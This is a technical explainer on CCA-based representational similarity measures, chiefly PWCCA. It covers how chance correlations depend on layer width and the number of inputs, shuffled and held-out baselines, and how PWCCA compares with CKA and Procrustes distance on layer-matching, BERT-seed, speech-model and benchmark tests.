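Chance correlations also affected the artificial test that Morcos and colleagues used to support their weighting. With 20 signal neurons out of 200, the 180 noise directions have accidental correlations averaging about 0.26, which raise the unweighted mean to about 0.33 from the 0.10 it would be without them.

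### More inputs or fewer dimensions

Using more inputs lowers the chance score, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, so halving the score takes four times as many inputs. For two layers of 768 neurons, bringing the root mean square of the canonical correlations down to 0.1 takes about 77,000 independent inputs.

A second remedy is to reduce each layer to its k largest principal components before running CCA, so that k replaces d in the formula. With 2,000 inputs, keeping 20 components lowers the root mean square from 0.62 to 0.10. However, the score no longer covers the discarded directions, and it depends on the choice of k.

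SVCCA usually keeps as many components as each layer needs to reach 99 per cent of its variance, so k can differ from layer to layer. With 2,000 inputs, two layers that each need 50 components have a root mean square chance correlation of 0.16, while two that each need 300 have 0.39. A trained network and an untrained one may well need different numbers of components, so a difference between two SVCCA scores could come from the threshold alone. Using the same k for every layer avoids this.

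### Fitting on one part of the data and scoring on another

An accidental match in one set of inputs would recur in another only by chance. Researchers who study speech models use this to remove most of the chance score. *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) used PWCCA to measure how closely each layer of eleven speech models matched external information, such as which word a segment of audio contained. The comparison with words used about 7,000 segments covering 500 different words. Without any precaution against accidental matches, a layer of 768 neurons would have had a root mean square chance correlation of about 0.33 with the word labels.

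Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the inputs into ten parts.
2. Find the canonical directions on eight of them.
3. Use the ninth to choose two regularisation constants, which keep the whitening step numerically stable.
4. Apply the chosen directions to the tenth part and compute the correlations there.

They did this with three different divisions of each of three separate speech samples and averaged the nine scores. Li, Hasegawa-Johnson and McElwain (2024), in *Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models on Children's Speech and Infant Vocalizations*, used a simpler version on about 30,000 speech sounds. They split the sounds into ten parts, fitted on nine, scored on the tenth, and averaged the scores over three test parts.

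Correlations on the held-out part scatter around zero when the data are unrelated. For related data, the held-out score tends to be too low, because directions fitted to a limited sample are only approximately right. The ordinary PWCCA score tends to be too high, so computing both gives a rough range for the true value. This range is wide when n is only a few times d.

The 2021 study held out no data, so it in effect reported scores on the data used for fitting, according to a footnote in its successor. The successor found similar trends with and without held-out data. This is to be expected, because the layers of one model mostly have the same width and therefore the same chance score, which shifts the whole curve without changing its shape.

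The score that unrelated data receives matters when comparing the heights of different curves. The 2021 study used about 150,000 frames of audio to compare layers with acoustic features, but only about 4,800 word segments to compare them with word meanings. For a layer of 768 neurons, the root mean square chance correlation is 0.07 for the frames and 0.40 for the word segments. Pasad and her co-authors warn readers to compare only the locations of the peaks and dips in such curves.

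### The shuffled baseline

The most general remedy leaves the score alone and estimates what chance would have produced. Shuffling the rows of Y pairs each input's activations in one network with a different input's activations in the other. This destroys any relationship between the layers while preserving everything about each layer separately, including its width, its variance and its outliers. Gröger and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure that works for any similarity measure:

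1. Compute the observed score, s.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, with K at least 200.
3. Pool the K shuffled scores with the observed one, sort them, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold, τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 scores.
4. If s is above τ, compute the calibrated score (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise the calibrated score is 0.
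5. Compute the p-value, (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s)/(K + 1).

Calibration leaves a perfect match at 1 and sets scores typical of chance to 0. The PWCCA score averages hundreds of correlations, so for an unrelated pair it varies little from shuffle to shuffle, and τ is only slightly above the chance score. Two layers of 768 neurons with a PWCCA score of 0.60 would have a calibrated score of about 0.11 with 2,000 inputs and about 0.47 with 10,000.

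The p-value is also less useful than the size of the calibrated score, because shuffled scores vary so little that even a tiny excess over chance is statistically significant. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, and every pair was significant at the 5 per cent level.

The calibration procedure was tested on independent random matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions, using both Gaussian numbers and distributions with more extreme values. For most measures, raw scores rose with the number of dimensions, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The procedure falsely detected a relationship in at most about 5 per cent of unrelated pairs, as intended, and it detected real shared signals more often as the signals grew stronger.

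In the appendix, PWCCA's score for unrelated data rises towards 1 as the width d approaches n, and stays there as d increases further. The mean of the canonical correlations peaks where d equals n and then falls, presumably because the calculation divides the sum of n − 1 perfect correlations by a growing d. SVCCA's score hardly changes with width because the method first reduces each layer to a small, fixed number of dimensions. Calibration brings all three scores to zero.

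For unrelated data, the mean squared canonical correlation exactly follows the d/n rule that Gröger and colleagues derive for CKA, up to d = n − 1. The mean correlation falls more slowly, roughly with the square root of d/n. With ten times as many inputs as neurons, d/n is 0.1 but the mean chance correlation is still about 0.27. Gröger and colleagues therefore understate the problem when they say that measures based on CCA don't follow the rule and attribute PWCCA's chance score to what happens near and beyond d = n.

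Shuffling tests only whether two layers are related at all, and layers from two networks that receive the same inputs nearly always are. In one simulation, Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks and found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero. This would not hold for PWCCA in general. If both networks are linear and at least as wide as their inputs, each can reproduce the inputs exactly, so the two layers are linear transformations of each other and score 1 with any number of inputs. Shuffling can't remove this similarity, because it is real. A comparison with untrained networks is needed to judge whether it has anything to do with learning.

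### Picking the best of many layers

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, and the highest of 144 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Deeper networks give more pairs, so they can look more alike for this reason alone.

Calibrating each pair of layers separately does not solve the problem, because the highest of many calibrated scores is still chosen for being high. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs once, apply that shuffle to all layers of the second network, recompute the whole grid of scores and record its maximum. They repeat this K times and compare the observed maximum with the K maxima from shuffled data. Using a single shuffle for all layers matters because neighbouring layers resemble each other, so their chance scores rise and fall together.

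In a simulation with unrelated networks of 2 to 128 layers, the highest raw CKA score and the highest separately calibrated score both rose with depth, but the scores from the corrected procedure did not. For CKA, 200 shuffles take about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card. PWCCA is much slower because every shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition. For a single pair with independent inputs, the formula d/(n − 1) gives a good idea of the score unrelated data would receive, without any shuffling.

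### What calibration does to a claim about larger models

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge, even between image models and text models. The evidence came from comparing models of increasing size, and larger models are usually both wider and deeper. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 image-text pairs, using the best-matching layers of each pair of models. Widths ranged from about one-fifth to eight times the number of inputs.

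They then measured how closely similarity tracked the capability of the language model.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (best fit after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap counts how many of an input's ten closest inputs are the same in both networks. Its chance level is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, or about 0.01 here. This level does not depend on width, so calibration removed little from the scores.

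Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but that the evidence for convergence in overall geometry largely disappears. The remaining correlation of 0.45 is well above zero. However, accounting for model size removed roughly half of a well-known trend in CKA, and none of the trend remained with the bias-corrected version.

They give no such figures for PWCCA. It would have been useless in this experiment because, with 1,024 inputs, any two layers with at least 1,023 independent neurons each have a score of exactly 1.

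### Tokens from one sequence are not independent

The formula assumes that rows are independent. Using every token or audio frame as a row gives language and speech models more rows, but it breaks this assumption. Tokens from the same sentence share a topic and a writer, and in a Transformer each token's activations depend on the tokens around it. The 180,000 audio frames in the 2022 speech study came from only 500 utterances.

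As an extreme case, suppose that two unrelated networks each give identical activations to all the tokens within a sequence, and that a researcher collects 50,000 tokens from 100 sequences. Each activation matrix then has only 100 distinct rows. If both layers have at least 99 independent neurons, every canonical correlation is 1. Shuffling individual tokens would nonetheless give an estimated chance score of about 0.04, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the perfect score reflects a real similarity between the networks.

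Actual tokens lie between this case and full independence. For the 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences that Kornblith and colleagues used, the root mean square chance correlation between two layers of 768 neurons would be 0.10 if all tokens were independent and 0.51 if each sentence counted only once.

Gröger and colleagues advise restricting the shuffle when inputs come in groups. One option is to shuffle whole sequences, trimmed to equal length if necessary, and keep the tokens inside each in order. The baseline then includes chance matches that arise from having few sequences. It also includes any similarity that comes from token position, because the third token of one sequence is still paired with the third token of another. The other option is to shuffle tokens only within their own sequence. That baseline keeps any similarity in how the networks represent whole sequences, so a score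 above it means that they also represent individual tokens similarly.

In held-out scoring, an accidental match can recur in the test data if some tokens of a sequence are used for fitting and others for testing. A simple solution is to use one row per sequence, for example by averaging over its tokens, although this reduces n. Even then, closely related sequences, such as versions of the same protein from different species, are not fully independent.

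### Are wider networks more alike?

Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that wider networks converge to more similar solutions. They trained groups of five convolutional networks on small photographs, multiplying the width of every layer by a factor between 0.25 and 7, and used PWCCA to compare the networks within each group. The distance between networks fell as width increased. Across pairs of networks, distance and test accuracy had a correlation of −0.96.

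Chance could have produced a trend in this direction. The final convolutional layer had 128 filters in the narrowest networks and 3,584 in the widest. If Morcos and colleagues had compared whole layers on the 50,000 training images, the chance score would have risen from about 0.04 to about 0.23.

Morcos and colleagues avoided this by sampling 128 filters at random from the final layer of every network, so that the matrices always had the same size. The chance score was then the same at every width and can't explain the trend. However, sampling leaves out most of a wide layer and none of the narrowest. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work showing that sampling a limited number of neurons distorts both SVCCA and CKA. Morcos and colleagues argue that this bias should make wide networks look less alike than they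 are, which would weaken the trend they found.

The −0.96 correlation with accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears, because width raised both similarity and accuracy. The two would be correlated across widths even if they were unrelated among networks of the same width. Morcos and colleagues suggested that the distance might predict test accuracy without a separate validation set, but that would require the relationship to hold at a fixed width.

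They also computed the distances on the training images, whose labels the networks had already learned. In their experiment with correct and scrambled labels, the networks that memorised scrambled labels gave nearly identical outputs on the training images but not on new ones. Fitting the same labels can evidently make networks look alike near the output. Similarly, Kornblith and colleagues found that the second-to-last layers of two networks trained on the same ten classes of photographs shared only about ten dimensions. Wider networks may be more alike partly because they separate the ten classes more cleanly.

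Kornblith and colleagues confirmed the effect of width with CKA on test images, which answers part of this objection. But Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a simple model of two layers with a fixed amount of shared signal, CKA rises to 1 as the layers grow wider and the number of inputs stays the same. The 128 sampled filters control for width better, and the test images are better data. An experiment with both would show how much of the effect remains.

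## How PWCCA does on tests with known answers

Researchers test similarity measures on cases where they know part of the answer, because nobody knows the true similarity of two neural networks. If two networks have the same design and are trained on the same data from different random weights, each layer in one should match the corresponding layer in the other. The similarity score should fall when a change damages a network but barely move when the change is harmless. Across many networks, larger differences in activity should go with larger differences in performance.

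PWCCA has a mixed record on these tests. It matches the layers of some Transformers almost perfectly but does no better than chance on a convolutional network. In speech research, it is among the best predictors of how useful a layer will be, but on a recent benchmark its scores had little or no relation to behaviour. Much of this variation seems to come from the sizes of the activation matrices and the contents of the second matrix.

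### CKA and orthogonal Procrustes distance

Most of the tests compare PWCCA with two measures that are invariant to rotation but not to every invertible linear map. Let X and Y be centred activation matrices with one row per input.

CKA compares pairs of inputs. The n × n matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product between the activations of every two inputs in one network, and YYᵀ contains the same for the other network. Linear CKA treats these two tables as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Kornblith and colleagues, who proposed CKA for comparing networks, show that the result also follows from much smaller matrices:

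CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Here ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a different kernel, such as one that gives more weight to inputs close together.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart two layers remain after the best possible rotation or reflection Q of one of them:

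d(X, Y) = min ‖Y − XQ‖²_F = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If both matrices are first scaled to have Frobenius norm 1, the distance lies between 0 and 2. Kornblith and colleagues covered this measure only in an appendix, but Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argue that researchers have overlooked it. The formula in their paper has the transpose on the wrong matrix for their layout, in which neurons are rows.

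The measures differ mainly in how much weight they give to the size of a direction. Suppose two layers each have one direction of size 3 and one of size 1, and each direction correlates only with its counterpart in the other layer. The table shows Procrustes distance d as a similarity, 1 − d/2.

| Measure | Large directions correlate at 0.9, small at 0.1 | Large at 0.1, small at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
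| Plain mean of canonical correlations | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Linear CKA | 0.80 | 0.02 |

PWCCA weights the large direction three times as heavily as the small one, Procrustes nine times, and CKA 81 times, so the small direction hardly affects CKA.

Ding and colleagues also consider a simple case where two layers have the same principal directions but different amounts of activity along them. Every measure based on CCA then gives a distance of zero, however much the amounts differ. The Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between the amounts.

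### Matching corresponding layers

Kornblith and colleagues proposed the layer-matching test as a sanity check. They trained ten networks of the same design from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often that layer was in the same position.

The test used a small convolutional network for photographs and the encoder of a translation Transformer, which has 12 sublayers alternating between attention and feed-forward steps. The Transformer's activity was recorded at four places within each sublayer. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

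| Measure | Convolutional network | Transformer: after normalisation | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After adding to residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of canonical correlations | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| SVCCA | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
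| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

The convolutional network has nine layers apart from its final outputs, so guessing would succeed 11.1 per cent of the time. PWCCA's success rate was the same. On the Transformer, where guessing would succeed 8.3 per cent of the time, PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four places.

Kornblith and colleagues note two facts that may help explain the difference. All the Transformer's sublayers have the same width, and methods based on CCA are sensitive to the number of inputs. The chance score depends on both width and the number of inputs. If each filter at each position in the picture counts as a neuron, the first layer of the convolutional network has 16,384 neurons and the last one before pooling has 2,304. With 50,000 training images, the root mean square chance correlation is about 0.21 between that late layer and its counterpart in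 the other network, and about 0.57 between the late layer and the other network's first layer.

Chance alone would therefore tend to match every layer to the widest layers of the other network. A wide early layer also contains enough detail about the picture for a linear map to reconstruct much of the later layers' activations. A measure that always picked the same layer would be right one time in nine, and PWCCA, at 11.1 per cent, may well be doing something close to this. In the Transformer, every candidate layer has the same width and therefore the same chance score, and there are far more tokens than neurons.

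The test assumes that two networks do the same work at the same depth; otherwise, the layer in the same position would be the wrong answer. This assumption evidently holds for this convolutional network, since CKA scores 99.3 per cent.

PWCCA's good result on the Transformer doesn't hold for every Transformer. In *ContraSim*, Rahamim and Belinkov (2023) repeated the test on five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their initial weights, using about 5,000 words in context. PWCCA matched 38 per cent of the layers correctly on newspaper text and 55 per cent on Wikipedia text, compared with 72 and 77 per cent for CKA. On image Transformers, PWCCA matched 45 to 47 per cent and CKA 75 to 78 per cent.

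All the layers in each of those models have the same width, so unequal chance scores can't be the reason. The reason might be the number of inputs. With 5,000 words and 768 neurons, the root mean square chance correlation is about 0.39, which makes real differences between layers harder to detect. But the networks, their training and the texts also differed, so testing this explanation would require varying only the number of inputs.

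Rahamim and Belinkov also trained their own measure on examples of matching and non-matching layers. It scored 100 per cent on the kind of text it was trained on and 85 to 94 per cent on the other kind. Layers evidently contain more information that could identify them than either PWCCA or CKA uses.

One weakness of CKA here is that its accuracy depends on the kernel. After the addition to the residual stream, a kernel that emphasises nearby inputs raised its accuracy on Kornblith's Transformer from 73.6 to 98.1 per cent, but a narrower version of the same kernel gave only 76.2 per cent. However, CKA was the only measure to show that, after the scaling step, attention sublayers resembled each other and feed-forward sublayers resembled each other. Plain CCA can't detect this pattern because scaling doesn't change its results.

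Layer matching tests only the order of the scores. A measure would pass even if corresponding layers scored 0.3, as long as all other pairs scored lower. The test therefore doesn't help interpret a single PWCCA score of 0.6.

### BERT models that differ only in their seed

Ding and colleagues compared distances between layers of different networks with distances between layers of the same network. They used five pairs of standard BERT models, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. The models differed only in the random seed used for pre-training. For each layer of one model in a pair, they measured the distance to every layer of both models.

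The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two models with different seeds was greater than the distance between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model, including the first and the last. The CKA distance between the two seventh layers was smaller than the distance between layer 7 and layer 4 or 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance fell between these two results, since it was greater within a model than between the two seventh layers only when the layers compared were four or five apart.

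As an explanation, Ding and colleagues suggest that the random seed affects the small directions most, whereas the layers of a single network tend to pass them on. This fits the Transformer's design, in which the residual stream carries much of the earlier content forward, and a linear map can recover that content even where it is faint. PWCCA gives each small direction little weight, but BERT has hundreds of them, so together they can still affect the score.

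This result is not necessarily a failure of PWCCA, since it may be true that layer 7 can be reconstructed more accurately from layer 12 of its own network than from layer 7 of another. But it is a problem for anyone who reads a large PWCCA distance as evidence that two networks have learned different things, because these models learned the same task from the same text and still came out far apart.

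The remedy is a seed baseline, the score between two networks trained the same way from different random weights. If a pre-trained BERT scores 0.6 against some other network, that suggests a substantial difference when two pre-trained BERTs score 0.9 on the same inputs, but little more than the variation between seeds when they score 0.65.

### Deleting part of a layer

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of a BERT layer one after another, starting with the smallest, and measured the distance between the reduced layer and the original. They counted the deletions as detectable once this distance exceeded the seed baseline, which is the distance between models with different seeds.

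To see how much the deletions mattered, the researchers trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using only the layer's activations. The probe was 80 per cent accurate on the intact final layer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
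| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA missed most of the damage, as expected of a measure that gives small directions so little weight. PWCCA detected the damage first, even though its large distance between seeds put it at a disadvantage. Its sensitivity to small directions, which hurt its results in the comparison of seeds, helps here.

PWCCA's result depends on how it is calculated. Under the 2018 formula, a layer scores 1 if it can be reconstructed from a wider one, so the score would stay at 1 until nothing was left of the layer and would not show the deletions. Ding and colleagues' scores did show them, so they must have spread the weights over all the directions of the intact layer and assigned a correlation of zero to those with no match in the reduced layer.

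### Distance and differences in performance

The two tests so far rest on intuitions about what ought to count as similar. Ding and colleagues replaced these with a comparison between distance and measured performance:

1. Collect a set of representations that vary in some respect, such as seed or depth.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference.
3. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
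4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the differences.

A measure does well if the representations it places far from the reference also perform very differently. A correlation near 1 is unlikely, because a single task covers only one of the ways networks can differ. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations for language models.

| What varies | Task | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
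|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed and layer | Probe: question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pre-training seed and layer | Probe: film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pre-training seed and deleted components | Probe: film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

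The first three rows confirm the simpler tests: PWCCA is weakest when depth varies and strongest when components are missing.

HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that judge whether one sentence follows from another by looking for shared words. Ding and colleagues used 100 models that other researchers had fine-tuned from a single pre-trained BERT. All 100 did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. Distances computed on ordinary sentences partly predicted these differences, with a last-layer correlation of 0.57 for PWCCA and only 0.19 for CKA. Some of the sensitivity to seeds that looked like a defect in the previous tests therefore corresponds to real differences in behaviour.

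PWCCA did much worse in the last two rows, where the pre-training seed also varied. It may work best among networks with a common starting point, whose small directions still line up. The evidence for this is weak, because the other measures fell almost as much and the accuracies on HANS were more spread out, which makes them easier to predict.

It is less clear that the projection weights contribute anything. Ding and colleagues write that PWCCA performs far better than the plain mean of the canonical correlations, but their appendix supports this only for the deletion of components, where PWCCA reached 0.96 in the last layer and the plain mean reached 0.81. When seed and depth varied, the plain mean had the higher correlation on both probes, at 0.85 and 0.86. It was also slightly higher on HANS in the last layer, at 0.61. The p-values given for the plain mean's seed and depth results don't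 fit the sign of the correlations, so those two figures may be wrong.

For image networks there are no PWCCA results at all, because the layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

### Predicting the usefulness of speech-model layers

PWCCA is a standard tool among researchers who study speech models, and they have good evidence for using it. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) compared it with CKA, Procrustes distance, linear classifiers and mutual information. Mutual information here measures how much knowing an activation's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label.

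The comparison covered two sizes each of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec, three speech models pre-trained on unlabelled audio. Pasad first scored every layer for how well it matched three kinds of information: the speech sound in a segment, the identity of a word, and a set of attributes describing the word's meaning. Pasad then froze each model, trained a small network on the output of one layer at a time, and recorded how well it performed on four tasks: recognising speech sounds, transcribing speech, and two tests of understanding spoken commands. A good measure should give high scores to the layers that perform well on these tasks.

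PWCCA and linear classifiers tracked performance better than CKA and mutual information. Linear classifiers usually worked well for comparing layers of one model, but across models, many layers with equally high classification accuracy performed differently on the tasks. PWCCA scores rose more steadily with performance, so they were also useful for comparing layers of different models. The main exception was PWCCA's score for speech sounds, which tracked performance less well than its score for words, largely because of data2vec.

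CKA scores never exceeded 0.4 for sounds and words or 0.2 for meaning. CKA ranked the layers in roughly the right order, but layers that performed equally well could have very different scores. Procrustes distance failed on word meanings. It gave almost every layer a similarity near zero, and some distances were above 2, which is mathematically impossible and points to a numerical error.

PWCCA's scores for word content had an average rank correlation of 0.90 with performance across ten combinations of model and task. A common alternative is to train a weighted mixture of all the layers and see which get the most weight. Those weights had a correlation of only 0.66, even though they came from training on the task itself. For the tasks that involve meaning, the most useful layer was always among the three with the highest PWCCA scores for words.

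Pasad cautions that the study used only four tasks and one type of small network for each. Two layers of one model had a respectable PWCCA score of 0.6 but could not be trained to transcribe speech.

### Why labels are an easier case than a second network

These results don't contradict the poor ones on BERT, because Pasad compared a network's representations with a matrix of labels rather than with a second network. This changes the problem in several ways.

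A matrix of labels has one column for each category, with a 1 where the input belongs to that category and a 0 elsewhere. With 39 speech sounds, centring leaves 38 independent columns, so CCA finds at most 38 meaningful pairs. A layer of 768 neurons has hundreds of other directions, but these are unpaired and don't enter the average. The same is true when a layer is compared with acoustic features, such as the energy in each of a limited number of frequency bands. When two BERT layers are compared, all 768 pairs enter the average, including the many small directions that depend on the random seed.

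Invariance to linear maps also suits this purpose, because the small network trained on a layer can rescale and mix the layer's neurons freely. CCA with a matrix of labels is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, a classical classification method, so PWCCA and linear classifiers gave similar results, as expected.

The same reasoning explains CKA's low scores. Suppose a layer separates all 39 sounds perfectly, but most of its activity represents the speaker's voice. A linear classifier would do very well on this layer. Its CKA with the labels would be low, because inputs from the same speaker lie close together in the layer, while the labels group them by sound.

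Finally, the labels have a known meaning and stay the same from layer to layer, so a high score means that the layer contains information about speech sounds. When PWCCA compares two networks instead, a high score means only that they have something in common, which could be the raw input. The speech research validates PWCCA as a way to find known information in a layer, but not as a way to measure how much two networks have learned in common.

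### Recovering known groups of networks

In an early check on PWCCA, Morcos and colleagues compared 200 convolutional networks of identical design, trained on the same photographs with different initial weights and learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights. They computed the distance between the eighth layers of every pair of networks and found five clusters, one very unlike the other four.

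Earlier work had also sorted these networks by ablation, which means deleting more and more filters and recording how quickly performance falls. Plotting the networks' robustness to ablation against their error on new data revealed clusters too. The two sets of clusters matched almost perfectly, although all 200 networks fitted their training data about equally well.

The agreement is impressive, but the clusters also matched the learning rates. If the learning rate affects both internal activity and robustness to ablation, the two methods would agree even if those properties had no direct connection. The check shows that PWCCA can detect a difference in training that does not appear in training performance. Morcos and colleagues did not report whether a simpler measure would have found the same clusters.

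A newer study, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026), tested how well similarity measures separate known families of vision models. It used 35 models and defined the families by architecture and type of training. For each measure, the study divided the gap between average similarity within families and between families by the spread of the scores. This ratio was 3.95 for a method that correlates the two networks' tables of differences between inputs, 3.91 for linear CKA, and 3.59 for a method that pairs up individual neurons. More flexible mappings, such as linear regression, separated the families less well.

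Wu and colleagues also include a measure labelled PWCCA, but they define its weights as Gröger and colleagues do. With variates of unit length, the result is close to the plain mean, so the study is a weak test of projection weighting.

### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde and colleagues released a much larger set of tests in 2025, called ReSi (short for Representational Similarity). It covers 14 architectures for images, text and graphs, trained on seven datasets with ten seeds each. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) used it to compare their own measures with 24 existing ones, including PWCCA.

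Two of the tests resemble those of Ding and colleagues. Both use the 45 pairs formed by ten networks that differ only in their seed. The first test correlates each measure with the difference in accuracy between the two networks of a pair, and the second with the difference in their outputs on individual inputs. A positive correlation means that networks with less similar activity also behave less similarly.

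| Network and test | PWCCA | SVCCA | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, accuracy | −0.33 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| BERT, outputs | −0.32 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| ResNet18, accuracy | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| ResNet101, accuracy | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| VGG11, accuracy | −0.18 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| VGG19, accuracy | 0.11 | −0.30 | 0.03 | −0.20 |

The last four rows are for image networks. With only 45 pairs, a correlation would have a standard error of about 0.15 even if the pairs were independent. They aren't independent, because each network appears in nine of them. PWCCA's results for images are therefore indistinguishable from zero, and so are most of the others.

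The result for BERT's outputs is harder to dismiss, because PWCCA's correlation was negative while those of SVCCA, Procrustes distance and CKA were all 0.40 or more. PWCCA may have done badly because there were too few inputs. The BERT models classified film reviews from a dataset called SST-2, whose standard validation set has only 872 sentences. If the benchmark used those sentences, with one row for each, at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations between two BERT layers would be exactly 1, whatever the networks had learned.

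Other results in the same table fit this explanation. SVCCA, which discards directions with little variance before running CCA, did well on the outputs. The eigenspace overlap score, which like CCA depends only on the subspaces that two layers span, correlated at −0.38 with accuracy and −0.21 with outputs. The table has no PWCCA score for SmolLM2, a larger language model, as one would expect if its layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

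The measures that Khandait and Gerken propose combine several layers of each network before comparing them. Their version of CKA had a correlation of 0.43 on the test of BERT's accuracy, the highest of any measure. On the antonym and number tests, which every measure had failed in 2021, its correlations were 0.41 and 0.20, compared with 0.20 and 0.03 for PWCCA. But it scored lower than ordinary CKA on BERT's outputs and on both ResNets.

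## What untrained networks share with each other and with trained ones

An untrained network's weights are random but stay the same from one input to the next, so the same photograph always produces the same activations, and similar photographs usually produce similar ones. If two untrained networks receive the same inputs, anything their layers have in common must come through those inputs. Kornblith and colleagues note that the information two layers share can't exceed the information either one shares with the input.

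The shared part can be large. Morcos and colleagues measured it as a control in their width experiment by comparing 128 filters from each network before and after training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The approximate PWCCA scores were as follows.

| Pair compared | Narrowest networks | Widest networks |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained networks | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Two trained networks | 0.53 | 0.72 |

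Untrained networks had similarity scores far above the chance level of about 0.04 for all the training images, even at the end of a deep network. Greater width raised their scores by only 0.04, compared with 0.19 for trained networks, so most of the effect of width came from training.

In theory, the layers of untrained networks should become indistinguishable under CCA as their width grows without limit, because all their neurons are then drawn from the same distribution of functions. In the experiment, the similarity score for untrained networks stopped rising at a width of about 1,000 filters, presumably because a sample of 128 filters includes only a small part of such a wide layer.

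### A random linear layer

The simplest untrained network is a single linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by random weights. Let Z be the matrix of raw inputs, with n rows and p columns. Two networks compute X = ZA and Y = ZB, where A and B are random matrices with p rows and d columns. If d = p, both A and B are almost certainly invertible, so

Y = XA⁻¹B

Each layer is then an invertible linear transformation of the other, so every canonical correlation and the PWCCA score are 1. The rotated and mixed copies of the four-input layer shown earlier could be two such layers. Making the layers wider than the input doesn't change the score, because the extra neurons are only linear combinations of the same p columns.

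In this case, differences between the networks' random weights do not lower the CCA score, which is 1. A researcher who saw only this score might conclude that the networks had learned the same thing.

If the layers have fewer neurons than the input has dimensions, each network keeps a different random part of the input. Suppose the inputs vary equally in all p directions and n is much larger than p. The argument behind the chance score then applies with p in place of n − 1, so the mean squared canonical correlation is d/p. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so two random linear layers of 768 neurons would have a root mean square correlation of 0.50. More photographs would not lower this correlation, but the chance level for layers of that width falls to 0.09 with 100,000 inputs.

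Real photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. Random weights pass on the directions with the most variation most strongly in both networks, so the networks' layers would overlap even more.

### Nonlinear layers and language models

CCA cannot undo a whole network that has a nonlinearity between layers, but much of each layer can still be predicted linearly from the input. ReLU, a common nonlinearity, replaces negative values with zero. In a very wide random network with ReLU after every layer, no constant terms and high-dimensional inputs that follow a bell curve, the best linear prediction from the inputs explains about 73 per cent of the variance in the first layer, 60 per cent in the second and 51 per cent in the third. The remaining variance comes from a nonlinear function of the same inputs, and wide untrained networks share much of it too.

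Language models start with something close to the linear case. Before training, the embedding table assigns a random vector to each token, which is equivalent to applying a random linear layer to one-hot token vectors. If a dataset contains no more distinct tokens than the layer has neurons, the embedding loses no dimensions, so the token vectors of two untrained models score 1 against each other. In a Transformer, the residual stream then carries those vectors forward, whether or not the later layers do anything useful.

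### What each baseline controls for

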